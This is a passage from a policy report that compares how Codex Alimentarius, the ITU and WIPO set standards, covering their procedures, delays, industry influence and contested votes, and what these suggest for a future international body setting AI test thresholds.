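| 2 | The secretariat arranges a first draft, or takes the experts' recommended limits |
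| 3 | Members and observers comment |
| 4 | The responsible committee discusses the comments and revises the text |
| 5 | The Commission considers the text for provisional adoption |
| 6 | Members and observers comment again |
| 7 | The committee discusses the text again |
| 8 | The Commission adopts the final text |

The Commission normally meets once a year, so a text that goes through all eight steps needs at least two Commission sessions after the first draft. If the committee recommends it, the Commission can skip the second round of comments and adopt the text at Step 5. This requires a two-thirds majority of the votes cast and saves about a year.

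The Commission can also choose an accelerated procedure at the start, with five steps and one round of comments. Members must first consider, among other things, whether new scientific information is likely to appear soon, and in AI it almost always would be. The Commission can also slow a text down by returning it to any earlier step or holding it at Step 8, according to an older edition of the rules that FAO published.

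### How long standards take

The residue committee sent the ivermectin limits to the Commission in October 2016, as the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Residues of Veterinary Drugs in Foods* reports, and the Commission adopted them in July 2017. At its October meeting, the committee held back the limits for zilpaterol, a drug that makes cattle put on more muscle, although JECFA had recommended them alongside the ivermectin limits. Commission members voted to adopt the zilpaterol limits only in November 2023, after more than a decade of debate (Jukes 2023, *Maximum residue limits for zilpaterol adopted by Codex Alimentarius Commission*).

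| Text | Starting point | Adoption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ivermectin in cattle | Experts recommend limits, November 2015 | July 2017 | 20 months |
| Baker's yeast | Commission approves the work, November 2024 | July 2026 | 20 months |
| "May contain" allergen labels | Committee proposes the work, May 2019 | July 2026 | About 7 years |
| Zilpaterol in cattle | Experts recommend limits, November 2015 | November 2023 | 8 years |

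The ivermectin and zilpaterol figures are adoption delays as defined in the formula above, because the experts had already settled the numbers. If an AI threshold that describes an ability stays useful for five years, a 20-month delay would leave 40 months of use. A test protocol that stays useful for 12 months would be out of date before members adopted it, and so would test content.

The allergen text took so long partly because it needed new science. The labelling committee proposed it as new work in May 2019, according to the University of Reading. FAO and WHO then held seven expert consultations. By 2021, experts had recommended reference doses, the amounts of an allergen's protein that would cause a reaction in only a small share of allergic people. The guidelines reached Step 5 in November 2024, as Food Compliance International's *Progress on allergen labeling at the 48th Session*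 (2024) reports. The committee finished them in 2026 (Leprêtre, 2026), about five years after experts had recommended the doses.

Codex has tried to speed up. After a review in 2002, FAO and WHO's *Report of the Evaluation of the Codex Alimentarius* recommended time limits for committees and more work between meetings. Under Codex's current rules, a new standard should not normally take more than five years, but the allergen guidelines took about seven.

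### The experts are a bottleneck

Codex members can add a drug to the experts' priority list, but Codex does not control how much work the experts can take on. According to FAO, it and WHO run and finance the expert committees independently of Codex. In 2025, Codex's pesticide committee discussed short-term ways to increase the capacity of the expert meeting that advises it.

FAO's governing conference approved an extra $500,000 for the Codex Secretariat in 2026–27, but this will not necessarily fund more science. FAO says the money will support reactivated committees, faster publication and digital systems. The expert committees that provide scientific advice also depend on the WHO, whose finances suffered when the United States left.

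Members have found a way to avoid some of the wait for JECFA evaluations. They asked JECFA whether its limits for emamectin, a treatment for sea lice in salmon and trout, could cover other fish. JECFA replied in 2015 that it would need data on how other species clear the drug. By 2024 the residue committee was using its own criteria to extend limits from one species to another. According to the US delegation's report, published by the USDA, the committee forwarded an emamectin limit for finfish, extended the ivermectin limit for milk to all other ruminants, and agreed on criteria for camels and their relatives.

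This saves the experts time, but it leaves more of the scientific judgment to government delegates. An AI body with too few testers would also be tempted to save their time this way.

### What members adopted in July 2026

About 600 delegates from 119 member countries and the EU attended the Commission's session in Geneva from 6 to 10 July 2026, according to Keller and Heckman's *Main Outcome of the 49th meeting of the Codex Alimentarius Commission*. They adopted every standard on the list, some with reservations, which let a member record its disagreement without blocking the standard.

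FAO's *Global food safety standards body Codex agrees on new guidance* explains that, under the new allergen guidelines, manufacturers should use "may contain" labels only when a risk remains after they have taken measures to control it and assessed it scientifically. Thailand worried about relying on reference doses alone, saying that most available laboratory methods were proprietary and hard for many countries to get, which could create trade barriers. Governments without strong testing institutes could raise the same objection to an AI threshold.

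Other texts covered vanilla, frozen dumplings, the reuse of water in food production, and labelling rules for emergencies. Members also extended the ivermectin limit to camel milk. The baker's yeast standard took less than two years (Henderson, 2026, *Codex Adopts Internationally Harmonized Precautionary Allergen Labeling at CAC49*), perhaps because it needed little new toxicology and traders wanted common requirements.

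Some of the changes tightened older limits. After reviewing newer estimates of what people eat, Codex lowered the permitted levels of one group of emulsifiers in 19 of 54 uses. The maximum for some fruit desserts fell from 5,000 to 100 mg per kilogram. Members also revised the 2011 guidelines on *Campylobacter* and *Salmonella* in chicken and the 2007 guidelines on *Listeria*. Codex can therefore tighten a text when the evidence changes, but it may not do so for more than a decade.

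Members were more cautious about new technology. The EU proposed principles for assessing the risks of new foods and production methods, and the proposal became one of the week's most disputed subjects. The Commission did not approve the work but set up a group to study existing national rules and report to the next session, probably in July 2027.

### How voluntary texts became a benchmark for trade

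Codex texts became more important in 1995, when the World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health took effect. The agreement names Codex as the source of international food safety standards. If a country's rules conform to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes that they comply with the agreement. A country may set stricter rules if it has a scientific justification, but an exporting country can challenge them. Codex texts are still voluntary, but a country that departs from them now risks losing a trade dispute.

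A dispute over sardines, which fell under a related WTO agreement on technical rules, showed how much a voluntary text could matter. EU law reserved the name "sardines" for a species common in European waters. A Codex standard allowed sellers to use the name for other species if they added a word or two, such as the country of origin. Peru, which exports a Pacific species, complained. In 2002 the WTO's appeal judges ruled that the EU should have based its rule on the Codex standard. They also held that a standard can count even if members did not adopt it by consensus.

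There is some evidence that negotiations became more contentious as a result. *Changing the Codex* (Veggeland and Borgen, 2002) examined how Codex changed after the WTO made it the reference point, using issues with large consequences for trade. Members adopted limits for growth hormones in cattle by a narrow vote in 1995, and zilpaterol took even longer to settle. But members had already fought over hormones in 1991, before the agreement existed, so the WTO cannot be the only cause. Members still adopt most texts without a vote, as they did in July 2026.

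Governments treat Codex as part of trade policy. US trade law, for example, requires the government to tell the public which food standards Codex is working on, according to the U.S. Codex Office's *International Standard-Setting Activities* (2026).

### What would happen if laws referred to AI tests

Companies and governments now have little reason to follow common AI tests, and a similar rule for AI would give them one. Suppose a trade agreement let a country block a foreign model only if the model failed an agreed test or the country had its own scientific justification. Developers would want their models to pass, and exporting governments would press for a threshold that their developers' current models could meet.

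An outdated test would then do more harm than it does now. A dangerous model that passed it could enter a market more easily, and a government that refused the model would have to justify the refusal. That would be hard without an AI equivalent of the steps that lead from an animal dose to an acceptable human intake.

An AI body might acquire this influence without seeking it. The WTO agreement in the sardine case covers technical rules for products and requires governments to use relevant international standards. It could plausibly apply to AI inside a robot or a medical device, but it probably would not cover a model that customers use over the internet, which looks more like a service.

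If a national law names a particular edition of a standard, the test in that edition stays in force after the standard is revised, until the legislature or regulator updates the reference. The USPTO had to make such an update for a small revision of the gene sequence format. A law could refer to the latest edition instead, but some governments would object to letting an international body change their rules automatically.

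It would be safer for laws to refer only to reporting rules at first. A country could, for example, refuse a model whose developer would not disclose the version, tools and budget behind its safety tests. Reporting rules stay useful for years, and governments have less reason to fight over them than over a threshold.

### Chemicals stay the same, and AI models do not

Ivermectin's acceptable daily intake rose fiftyfold, but the molecule stayed the same. Each new study could add to the older ones, so a limit for cattle milk was a reasonable starting point for camel milk. Results for one AI model are a much poorer guide to the next. A regulator that expected the Astra models to fail on Zero Energy because GPT-5.6 Sol had failed would have been badly wrong.

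A model's abilities can also change without a new version. For example, a harness raised Opus 4.6's score on one ARC-AGI-3 game from zero to nearly full marks. Toxicologists can divide a dose by 50 because they have some idea how much species and people differ, but a safety factor cannot easily cover a change like this one, since a score of zero multiplied by 50 is still zero.

JECFA's limits apply to a particular drug in a particular species and tissue. An AI result could similarly apply only to a named version with named tools and a stated budget, and lapse when the developer changed any of them. The testers would then have to start again every few months, whereas JECFA went four years between its 2015 and 2019 evaluations of ivermectin.

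## Who ends up writing the standards inside these bodies?

At Codex, the company that sells a pesticide usually pays for the studies behind the pesticide's limit. Supplying the evidence is one route to capture, where those a standard is supposed to constrain, or a few members, control it at the expense of its purpose. Wealthy states can also gain control by hosting and chairing committees, and funders by choosing what gets worked on. All of this happens to some extent at Codex, the ITU and WIPO, but it is much harder to show that it changed the standards.

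### Who attends Codex meetings

Codex publishes lists of participants, so researchers can count them. *Cracking the Codex*, a 1993 report for Britain's National Food Alliance, covered every committee that met between 1989 and 1991. It was written by advocates of Codex reform and endorsed by 47 public-interest groups. *Diet for a Corporate Planet* (Avery, 1993) gives its main results. Industry supplied 26% of all participants and 81% of the non-government members of national delegations. Nestlé had 30 experts on national delegations, while only 22 of the 105 participating countries sent more than 30 people. The writer David Korten, quoted in Powerbase's *Codex Alimentarius*, said that 26 of the 2,587 participants came from public-interest groups.

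Academic researchers Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues have since made similar counts for the nutrition committee, in *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (2021), and the labelling committee, in *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (2024).

| Committee | Period | Who is counted | Industry | Public-interest groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1989–91 | Everyone present | 26% | 1% |
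| Nutrition | 1989–91 | Everyone present | 47% | Not given |
| Nutrition | 2015–19 | National delegations | 28.5% | 1.1% |
| Labelling | 2016–23 | National delegations | 16.1% | 0.9% |

Counting observers, industry made up roughly 42–45% of everyone present at the nutrition committee, close to its share a generation earlier. The later figure for industry's share appears much lower because it leaves out observers, about 71% of whom came from industry.

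A seat on a national delegation gives a company more influence than observer status, because observers can't vote and a company employee on a delegation can sometimes stand in for the government's representative. In at least four delegations to the nutrition committee, the only delegate came from the food industry. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* (Silva, de Castro and colleagues, 2022) reports that 30 of the 37 delegations that attended most regularly between 2009 and 2019 included private-sector members at some point.

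Some of the averages in that study are too high because they skip years in which a delegation had no private-sector members. France comes first with 72.8%, but its average falls to about 66% once 2019 is included. That puts it just below Germany, which hosts the committee and averaged 68.2%.

### Did industry get what it wanted?

The nutrition committee spent years revising its standard for follow-up formula, a milk product for children aged six months to three years. The most disputed issue was cross-promotion, in which a company packages its infant formula and toddler milk almost identically so that advertising one also advertises the other. Many poorer countries wanted the standard to prohibit it by name. The US objected that Codex had not defined the term and that using it could create unnecessary trade barriers.

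In 2019 Australia proposed different wording, and eleven delegations that had supported the ban agreed to drop the term, as the exporting countries and the industry wanted. But the text the committee approved still prohibits images, statements and numbers that cross-promote formula for babies aged 6 to 12 months, so the health groups kept much of the substance.

A delegation's make-up did not reliably predict its position. Norway and Mexico had industry members but argued for the ban, while South Africa and the EU had none but argued against naming cross-promotion in the standard. Companies can persuade a government at home before its delegation leaves, and a government may also oppose a rule for its own reasons. Participation figures therefore show only who had the opportunity to influence a text.

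The labelling committee's work on front-of-pack nutrition labels also ended without a clear industry victory. Food companies and their allies opposed warnings such as "high in sugar". Twelve countries supported including warnings and 14 did not, and the final guidelines neither endorse nor prohibit them. Chile can keep its black warning labels, but if another country challenges them, it cannot cite a Codex text that recommends them.

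Companies have had more reason to attend Codex meetings since world trade law made Codex its reference point for food standards. According to *What You Don't Know About the Codex Can Hurt You*, the share of food-related complaints in WTO committees that cited a departure from Codex standards rose more than fivefold between 2007 and 2016.

### Why companies are there

Food companies say governments invite them because they know the subject. A Nestlé spokesperson told Avery that it was logical for authorities to ask the world's largest food company for technical help. Andrée Dooms, of the European pesticide makers' association, said industry supplied almost all the data behind pesticide limits, so regulators needed to be able to talk to it directly. An official who led the US delegation on veterinary drugs said many of the scientists on US delegations were there for their expertise and just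 happened to work in industry.

This is a good argument for letting companies explain their data, but a weaker one for letting them help decide how much risk the public should accept. Even perfect laboratory evidence would not settle that question, as Erik Millstone, a food policy researcher, told Avery. Melanie Miller, who had represented consumer groups at Codex, accepted that the committees needed some industry expertise but objected to the imbalance.

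### Hosts and chairs

A government that hosts a Codex committee pays for its meetings and appoints the chair. The chair decides when members have reached consensus and whether observers may speak. USDA's *U.S. Codex Program Officials* (2025) lists the ten committees on general subjects. The US hosts food hygiene and veterinary drug residues, China hosts food additives and pesticide residues, and Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Hungary and the Netherlands host one each. Middle-income countries host a larger share of the committees on particular foods. For example, Malaysia hosts the committee on fats and oils, and India hosts the one on spices.

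In September 2025, the chair of the veterinary drugs committee and the head of the US delegation to it worked in the same division of the US Food and Drug Administration. That arrangement would be uncomfortable in a dispute about an American product, though it doesn't mean the chair favoured the US.

The US had such a dispute over the cattle drug zilpaterol. It wanted limits for the drug, but the committee it hosts held them back, and members adopted them only in 2023. In a letter published by NASDA, the association of American state agriculture departments, 22 farm and food organisations thanked US officials for that result and credited years of work to build coalitions with like-minded members. One signatory, the Animal Health Institute, represents makers of veterinary drugs. Hosting the committee was evidently not enough for the US to get its way quickly. The companies' influence is hard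 to separate from the government's because both wanted the same thing.

### Chinese companies at the ITU

In late 2019, the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition, video monitoring, and city and vehicle surveillance (*Chinese tech groups shaping UN facial recognition standards*). The proposed standards would let surveillance equipment from different companies work together, according to Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* (2019). Developing countries often adopt ITU standards as policy, including countries where China had agreed to supply the equipment. A common standard could therefore help Chinese companies sell more of it.

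Richard Wingfield, a lawyer at the human rights group Global Partners Digital, told the Financial Times that African states tended to accept such proposals because they lacked the resources to write their own standards. Mehwish Ansari of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 said that almost no experts in human rights, consumer protection or data protection attended ITU standards meetings, as Hi-network's *Chinese tech companies to shape UN standards on facial recognition* (2023) reports.

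Submitting a proposal is normal at the ITU, where members write the drafts. American and European companies also dominate other organisations, such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, so they need the ITU less. Even an active contributor can fail to get a proposal adopted. In 2019 Huawei and its Chinese partners proposed a new internet design, called New IP, at the ITU. Western governments and internet engineers opposed it, and it failed to win agreement.

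### The large patent offices at WIPO

The five largest patent offices receive about 85% of the world's patent applications, so they have the most examiners and the most reason to improve the patent classification. They also discuss proposals privately, which gives them a head start. Individual applicants have less influence, even though their fees pay for most of WIPO's work. Even the largest, Huawei, files only about 2% of international applications.

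Poorer members can still delay standards at WIPO, as they did with the gene sequence standard, but the large offices wrote its text.

In about 2010, the FAO consultants Slorach, Kedera and colleagues described the same imbalance at Codex in *Options for enhancing developing country participation in Codex and IPPC activities*. Developing countries far outnumbered rich ones in the decision-making bodies but had much less part in what the consultants called "decision shaping". Most of the data and experts came from rich countries. Codex also treats silence as acceptance when the chair proposes adoption, so a delegation that cannot assess a draft in effect supports it.

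### What paying for participation achieved

The cost of attending meetings had kept many poorer Codex members away, so FAO and WHO set up a trust fund for them. UN News' *$40 million UN trust fund to help poor countries food safety forum* said the fund would run for 12 years. Between 2004 and 2015 it paid for 2,359 participants, or almost 200 a year, according to Codex Alimentarius' *FAO/WHO Codex Trust Fund*.

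A second fund started in 2016 and focused on helping countries prepare positions and collect data at home. This was a sensible change, since delegates without data can contribute little at meetings. Codex Alimentarius' *Codex Trust Fund* reports 43 projects in 62 countries and credits them with more proposals, positions and data from poorer members. Bhutan said the fund had helped it develop a standard for large cardamom, a spice it exports, according to Codex Alimentarius' *Coming soon*.

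The overall effect is hard to see in the attendance figures. Low-income countries provided about 7% of the delegations at the nutrition committee in 2015–19 and 5% at the labelling committee in 2016–23, but their share might have been even lower without the money. The funds also depended on donors, who could have used them to favour particular subjects or countries. Slorach and colleagues recommended that FAO and WHO keep control of spending if companies or foundations contributed.

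### Which remedies work?

**Conflict-of-interest rules** work best for people the organisation appoints itself, such as the scientists on JECFA, who must declare their interests. They are much harder to apply to national delegations, because each government chooses its own. Consumers Union (1998) welcomed a US proposal to clarify that private advisers were there to help the government and to seek a better balance among those advisers. Private-sector members still made up 23% to 36% of the US delegation to the nutrition committee each year between 2009 and 2019. Belgium, Sweden and Singapore regularly attended without private-sector members, so a government can manage without them if it has enough experts of its own.

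**Separate expert panels** keep company employees from making the scientific judgments, but the panels still depend on company data. Governments can also bring evidence directly to a committee, though Boatwright and colleagues found that this evidence often reflected what industry groups had submitted.

**Publishing contributions** takes few resources and makes the other remedies easier to enforce. The Codex studies were possible only because Codex publishes its participant lists and many of its comments, whereas the Financial Times needed leaked documents to report on the ITU proposals. Even so, Codex reports gave the number of countries for and against warning labels but did not always name them. Around 2000, members considered letting non-governmental observers into the Codex Executive Committee. According to CSPI, an American consumer group, the US draft position noted that consumer groups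 strongly supported this and the food industry did not.

Funded participation helps governments more than it helps public-interest groups, which seldom get places on delegations. Cheaper meetings may not help those groups much either. When the labelling committee met online in 2021, attendance rose by about half in most categories, but not among civil society organisations. *Increasing the public health voice in global decision-making on nutrition labelling* counted 225 observer organisations, of which 140 represented industry and 13 represented the public interest.

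### How capture would work in AI

Companies would influence an AI testing body most through the evidence they supply. A university that doubts a manufacturer's study of ivermectin can buy the drug and repeat the study, but nobody outside an AI company can repeat a test on an unreleased model without the company's permission. Developers already limit what evidence outside evaluators receive. They also know which tools and prompts get the most out of their models, so a protocol written without them might understate what the models can do. If developers write the protocol, however, they might deliberately make it understate those capabilities.

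At Codex, a drug company that withholds a toxicity study usually gets no limit for its product, so it has a reason to hand over the data. An AI developer can generally sell a model without any decision from an international body, so it benefits when evidence is missing. A treaty could reverse this by treating a missing result as a failed test. That would probably limit developers' influence more than banning them from meetings.

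Another problem is that AI developers want to hire the same people who can design a good test of hacking ability, and can pay them far more than a government or a treaty body. Even an honest evaluator may avoid a fight with a likely future employer. A long ban on moving to a developer would reduce the temptation, but it would also put off many of the few people qualified for the work. A milder rule could require evaluators to disclose job talks with a developer and stop working on its models. That would be easier to accept, but it wouldn't cover someone who merely hoped for an offer.

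A large developer might support stricter standards that put its competitors at a disadvantage, such as expensive tests that smaller companies could not afford, or a threshold that covered a rival's model but not its own. Including several developers would expose some of this self-interest, because they could criticise one another's proposals. It would help less where they all shared an interest, such as keeping thresholds high.

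Host governments would have the second most influence. The US supplied the draft behind the Network's *Best Practice* guide, and WAICO has its headquarters in Shanghai. The US or China could influence a standard by providing the staff, the first draft and the chair. Their interests would often match those of their own developers, as governments' and companies' interests did in the zilpaterol case. Funding would matter less if states paid compulsory dues, and much more if the body relied on voluntary gifts from a few companies.

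Developers could usefully help write test protocols and reporting rules, provided the body published their proposals under their names. Evaluators with no financial tie to a developer should choose the test content, and governments should set the thresholds without company employees in their delegations.

Adding more member states would not solve the problem. Codex grew from 169 to 188 members during the first trust fund, but membership does not guarantee attendance. Of the 134 members that attended the nutrition committee at least once between 2009 and 2019, 49 came to no more than two of its 11 meetings. Suppose an AI body grew from 40 members to 120 but still had only five that could test a frontier model themselves. The other 115 could not check a company's claims and would have to decide whom to believe.

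The larger membership would make it harder for one country to win a vote, but a committee can vote only on the drafts it receives. Putting the same effort into a few more public testing institutes, preferably outside the US and China, would give members another source of drafts and a second opinion on the evidence.

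## What happens when members vote on a technical question?

Members of Codex, the ITU and WIPO can outvote a minority, but they rarely do so on technical texts. When they have, the losing countries have mostly kept their existing rules. Codex members adopted limits for livestock growth drugs in contested votes in 1995, 2012 and 2023, and the EU kept its bans each time. In 2012 a majority at the ITU adopted changes to a telecommunications treaty, and 55 states declined to sign the revised treaty. WIPO's members instead waited for consensus on a broadcasting treaty, and still had no treaty after more than 25 years of talks.

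### Equal votes and a preference for consensus

Each member state has one vote in all three bodies, whatever its population, expertise or contribution to the budget. Different decisions require different majorities.

| Body | Ordinary decisions | Some weightier decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | Simple majority of votes cast | Two-thirds, to change or suspend the rules of procedure |
| ITU conferences | Simple majority of delegations present and voting | Two-thirds of accredited delegations, to amend the constitution |
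| WIPO General Assembly | Two-thirds of votes cast | Three-quarters, to take on the administration of a treaty |

The EU can vote in Codex on behalf of its member states, while the United States has one vote. In 2011 the EU cast 27 votes, one for each member state, after the secretariat had checked that all 27 were present, according to the session report reproduced by the University of Reading (2011).

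Codex members may vote on a standard only after every effort to reach consensus has failed, so opponents can also argue about whether that condition has been met. The chair decides whether members have tried hard enough, and the members can overrule the chair. In the 2011 debate on limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, some delegations were ready to accept the limits but not to vote on them. Members held a roll-call vote on how to vote, then a secret ballot on whether to vote on the limits at all. The limits stayed on hold for another year.

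Governments have good reasons for this reluctance. A majority gains little from a voluntary text if the main importers stay out. China told the 2011 session that it and the EU together produced 70% of the world's pork, and that a standard without them would damage Codex's credibility. Countries that win one vote also expect to lose others. The United States got the ractopamine limits it wanted in 2012 and still said that voting should be a rare exception, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012).

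The possibility of a vote can still help members reach consensus. A minority that expects to lose has a reason to accept a compromise, and a majority that is unsure it has enough votes has a reason to offer one.

### The Codex votes on growth drugs

All the drugs in these votes make animals grow faster or leaner. None of them treats a disease.

| Drug and year | For | Against | Abstentions | Share of votes cast in favour |
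|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five growth hormones, 1995 | 33 | 29 | 7 | 53% |
| Ractopamine, 2012 | 69 | 67 | 7 | 51% |
| Zilpaterol, 2023 | 88 | 49 | 11 | 64% |

The 1995 figures come from the Codex Alimentarius Commission's session report, the 2012 figures from WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug*, and the 2023 figures from Leprêtre. None of the limits would have passed under a two-thirds rule like the one in WAICO's founding agreement. Zilpaterol was four votes short of the 92 it would have needed.

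**Growth hormones.** Codex's expert committee, JECFA, had evaluated the five hormones in the late 1980s. It decided that the three natural ones needed no numerical limit if farmers used them properly, and recommended limits for the two synthetic ones. The European Community had banned all five, largely because consumers distrusted them after scandals over illegal use. At the 1995 session, its members wanted to wait for a scientific conference the Community was organising for later that year. That conference found no evidence of a health risk from controlled use.

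The vote on the limits was secret, but an earlier roll call on whether to postpone it shows how members were divided. Fourteen of the EU's fifteen members voted for delay, along with Norway, Switzerland, Russia, India and others, and lost 28 to 31. The United States, Canada, Australia, Brazil, China and Japan voted against delay.

These blocs were not fixed. At the same session, members voted 33 to 31 to postpone limits for bovine somatotropin, a hormone that makes cows give more milk. Hungary, Iran, Lebanon and South Korea had opposed delay on the growth hormones but supported it here, while the United Kingdom, Iraq and Kenya did the reverse. The somatotropin limits were still on hold in 2012.

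The United States had asked for the secret ballot. The Community's observer complained that it contradicted the Codex Commission's decision to be more transparent, and hinted that the Community might rethink its part in Codex. Several European governments dissociated themselves from that threat. In 2012 the EU itself asked for a secret ballot, and members agreed by 92 to 41. Secrecy protects small states from pressure by large trading partners, but it also prevents citizens from finding out how their governments voted. An AI body would face the same choice, and the pressure would probably come from the United States and China.

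JECFA set an acceptable daily intake for ractopamine of one microgram per kilogram of body weight in 2004 and confirmed it in 2006. In 2010 it examined new Chinese studies of pigs and estimated that people would consume about half that amount. China objected that its people also eat lungs and other offal, which can contain higher residues. According to a paper from the American Institute in Taiwan (2012), JECFA saw no health concern from offal but said that a separate limit for lung might be needed if people in China ate a lot of it.

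The EU relied on its own food safety agency, which thought the human evidence, a study of six volunteers, was too limited to support an acceptable intake. JECFA's secretary replied that the agency had reviewed only JECFA's published evaluation, not the raw data. Opponents also argued that farmers should not give animals drugs just to make them grow, and that Codex should consider consumers' concerns. The same delegations raised both the scientific and the ethical objections, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

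A group of eleven members, including the United States, China and the EU, failed to find a compromise. In July 2012 Ghana asked for a vote. Members decided by 68 to 64 to hold one and then adopted the limits by 69 to 67. If one country had changed sides, the vote would have tied and the limits would not have passed.

Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork* called the result a big win for American, Brazilian and Canadian trade interests. China, India, Russia and the EU had opposed the limits, according to the Council of the EU's *Ractopamine* (2012). The EU and China kept their bans. Within a year Russia was turning away American meat that lacked proof it was free of the drug. Several large American meat companies later stopped accepting animals raised on ractopamine, mainly to sell to China. Alemanno and Capodieci, in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*,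 expected another endless transatlantic trade dispute, but nobody took the bans to a WTO panel in the decade after the vote.

**Zilpaterol.** In 2012 the EU and others opposed even asking JECFA to evaluate this drug, arguing that the EU would block consensus whatever the experts found. FAO's legal counsel advised that members had always sent JECFA drugs that met the criteria for evaluation, and members sent this one too.

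Ten years later, the chair sent members a letter telling them to prepare for a vote (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2022). They voted to adopt the limits provisionally at Step 5, but a motion to suspend the rules and go straight to final adoption failed (University of Reading, 2022), which added a year to the process.

The chair and vice-chairs consulted nearly 90 members before the next session, in November 2023. Leprêtre reports that almost everyone there accepted JECFA's assessment, although Thailand and some others wanted it to cover more edible tissues. The UK proposed a footnote saying that countries should trade in meat produced with zilpaterol only by mutual agreement. China supported it, but other members thought it would create a second class of standards. Members then voted 86 to 51 to move the limits to the final step and 88 to 49 to adopt them. The EU, with 26 member states present,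 accounted for about half of the votes against.

The margin was much wider than in 2012, partly because some governments treated the safety of the meat and farmers' use of the drug as separate questions. Indonesia bans zilpaterol at home but accepted the limits. Other developing countries wanted an agreed limit to check imports against. The EU kept its ban despite the agreement on the science.

Better tests might therefore do less to settle arguments about AI thresholds than their designers hope. Even if every government accepted AISI's finding that two models broke into the Zero Energy network, some would still refuse to treat it as a reason to delay a release.

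### What a narrow win was worth at the WTO

The United States and Canada challenged the European hormone ban at the WTO in 1996, the year after the Codex vote. The panel ruled in 1997 that it made no difference whether Codex members had adopted a standard by consensus or by a narrow majority. In 1998 the appeal judges gave countries more room to be stricter than Codex, but Europe still lost because its risk assessments did not support the ban.

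Europe still kept the ban. In 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year, and Canada against C$11.3 million. In 2009 the EU and the United States began to settle. The EU opened a duty-free quota for high-quality beef from cattle raised without the hormones, and the United States withdrew its extra duties in stages. In 2019 the EU agreed to reserve most of the quota for American producers.

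The four-vote win strengthened exporters' legal case, allowed them some retaliation and eventually gave them a larger market for a different kind of beef, but it did not get hormone-treated beef into Europe. Compensation is a reasonable remedy for lost beef sales, but it would do little for countries harmed by an AI model that its home government had released in defiance of an agreed threshold.

### Dubai in 2012

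In December 2012 ITU members met in Dubai to revise the International Telecommunication Regulations, a 1988 treaty. The ITU's secretary-general had promised that they would decide by consensus. The main disputes were over new articles on network security and bulk email, and over a non-binding resolution that gave the ITU a role in internet policy. The United States and its allies feared that some governments would use the articles to justify controlling the internet.

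Late one night the chair asked delegations to raise their nameplates so he could gauge opinion. He then treated the resolution as adopted but insisted there had been no vote. The next evening Iran called for a vote on a sentence in the preamble about states' right of access to international telecommunication services. The sentence passed 77 to 33, with 8 abstentions, and the United States announced soon afterwards that it would not sign the treaty.

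Eighty-nine states signed, including Russia, China, Brazil and many African and Arab countries. Fifty-five did not sign at the time, including the United States, Japan, India and the members of the EU. The Regulations are binding, but a new version applies only to states that consent to it. The 2012 text therefore took effect in 2015 among the states that had accepted it, and the 1988 text continued to govern relations with the rest.

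Having two versions did little practical harm because telephone and internet companies connect their networks mainly under commercial contracts and technical standards. Two versions of an AI threshold would matter more, because the same model could pass under one and fail under the other, and its developer would prefer to release it where it passed.

Members kept arguing about whether to reopen the treaty. The title of ITU's *Resolution 146 (Rev. Dubai, 2018)* (2018) referred to "periodic review and revision" of the treaty, which members shortened to "periodic review" in ITU's *Resolution 146 (Rev. Bucharest, 2022)* (2022). An expert group open to all member states then studied the treaty for three years. Belarus, Tajikistan and two Russian telecom companies were among those proposing next steps on revision at the group's last meeting, according to *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International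 Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) by RCC, an association of communications authorities from former Soviet states.

The dispute resumed at the Doha conference in November 2026. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* reports that a group of African countries proposed changes to the review resolution two days before the opening. Some other proposals would have reopened negotiations, and others would have ended the review. The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) opposed a new treaty conference because it risked repeating the split of 2012. The society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet, attended as an observer without a vote.

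Gibson describes the Doha outcomes as a consensus, and 158 of the 179 states present signed the final texts. But according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*, the ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how members had resolved the treaty dispute, and it restricted the provisional texts to authorised users. At the end of November, outsiders could not tell whether members had agreed to reopen the treaty, dropped the idea or postponed the argument again.

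### WIPO's broadcasting treaty

WIPO's members began discussing a treaty for broadcasters in 1998. Broadcasters wanted stronger rights against people who retransmit their signals without permission. In 2006 the General Assembly approved a final conference for the following year, on condition that members first agreed on the treaty's aims, its scope and what it would protect. They could not agree, and by 2025 they still had not called the conference.

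Members disagreed about whether the treaty should cover internet transmissions and whether broadcasters should get broad exclusive rights or only protection against signal theft. They also disagreed about exceptions for teaching, libraries and news. During the talks, YouTube launched (in 2005) and many viewers moved to streaming, so drafters had to keep reconsidering what counted as a broadcast.

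WIPO's rules would have allowed a two-thirds majority to call the conference anyway. Members held back largely because a treaty without the big broadcasting markets would have protected few of the signals that people want to steal. They also knew that waiting sometimes leads to agreement. In May 2024 they adopted a treaty on patents and genetic resources by consensus, 25 years after Colombia first raised the subject. An AI threshold with a useful life of five years would be 20 years out of date after a process that long.

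### Voting rules for an AI body

A simple majority vote would let an AI body act quickly, but the majority might consist of states with no frontier developers. They could set a threshold for models built in the United States and China, and those two governments could ignore it as the EU ignored the ractopamine limits. Ignoring an AI threshold would be worse in one respect, because it would expose other countries to the risk. The EU is a large importer, so keeping its ban mainly protected its own consumers, at exporters' expense.

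Under consensus, the United States or China could block any threshold that covered its own developers' models. A state with no developers could also block a threshold to get something in return, much as the dispute over development policy delayed WIPO's gene sequence standard.

It takes two states to stop a text at the last stage of the ITU's fast procedure, which is a small improvement. But the United States or China could probably find the one ally it would need to block an AI standard.

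**Double majorities** would require a proposal to win a majority of all members and a majority of the states with frontier developers, so neither the states with developers nor those without could set a threshold alone. The ozone treaty has a broadly similar rule. But the group with developers would be tiny. If it contained only the United States and China, a majority would require both, giving each a veto. If it contained five states, three could outvote the United States, and the body would again have a threshold that the United States might ignore.

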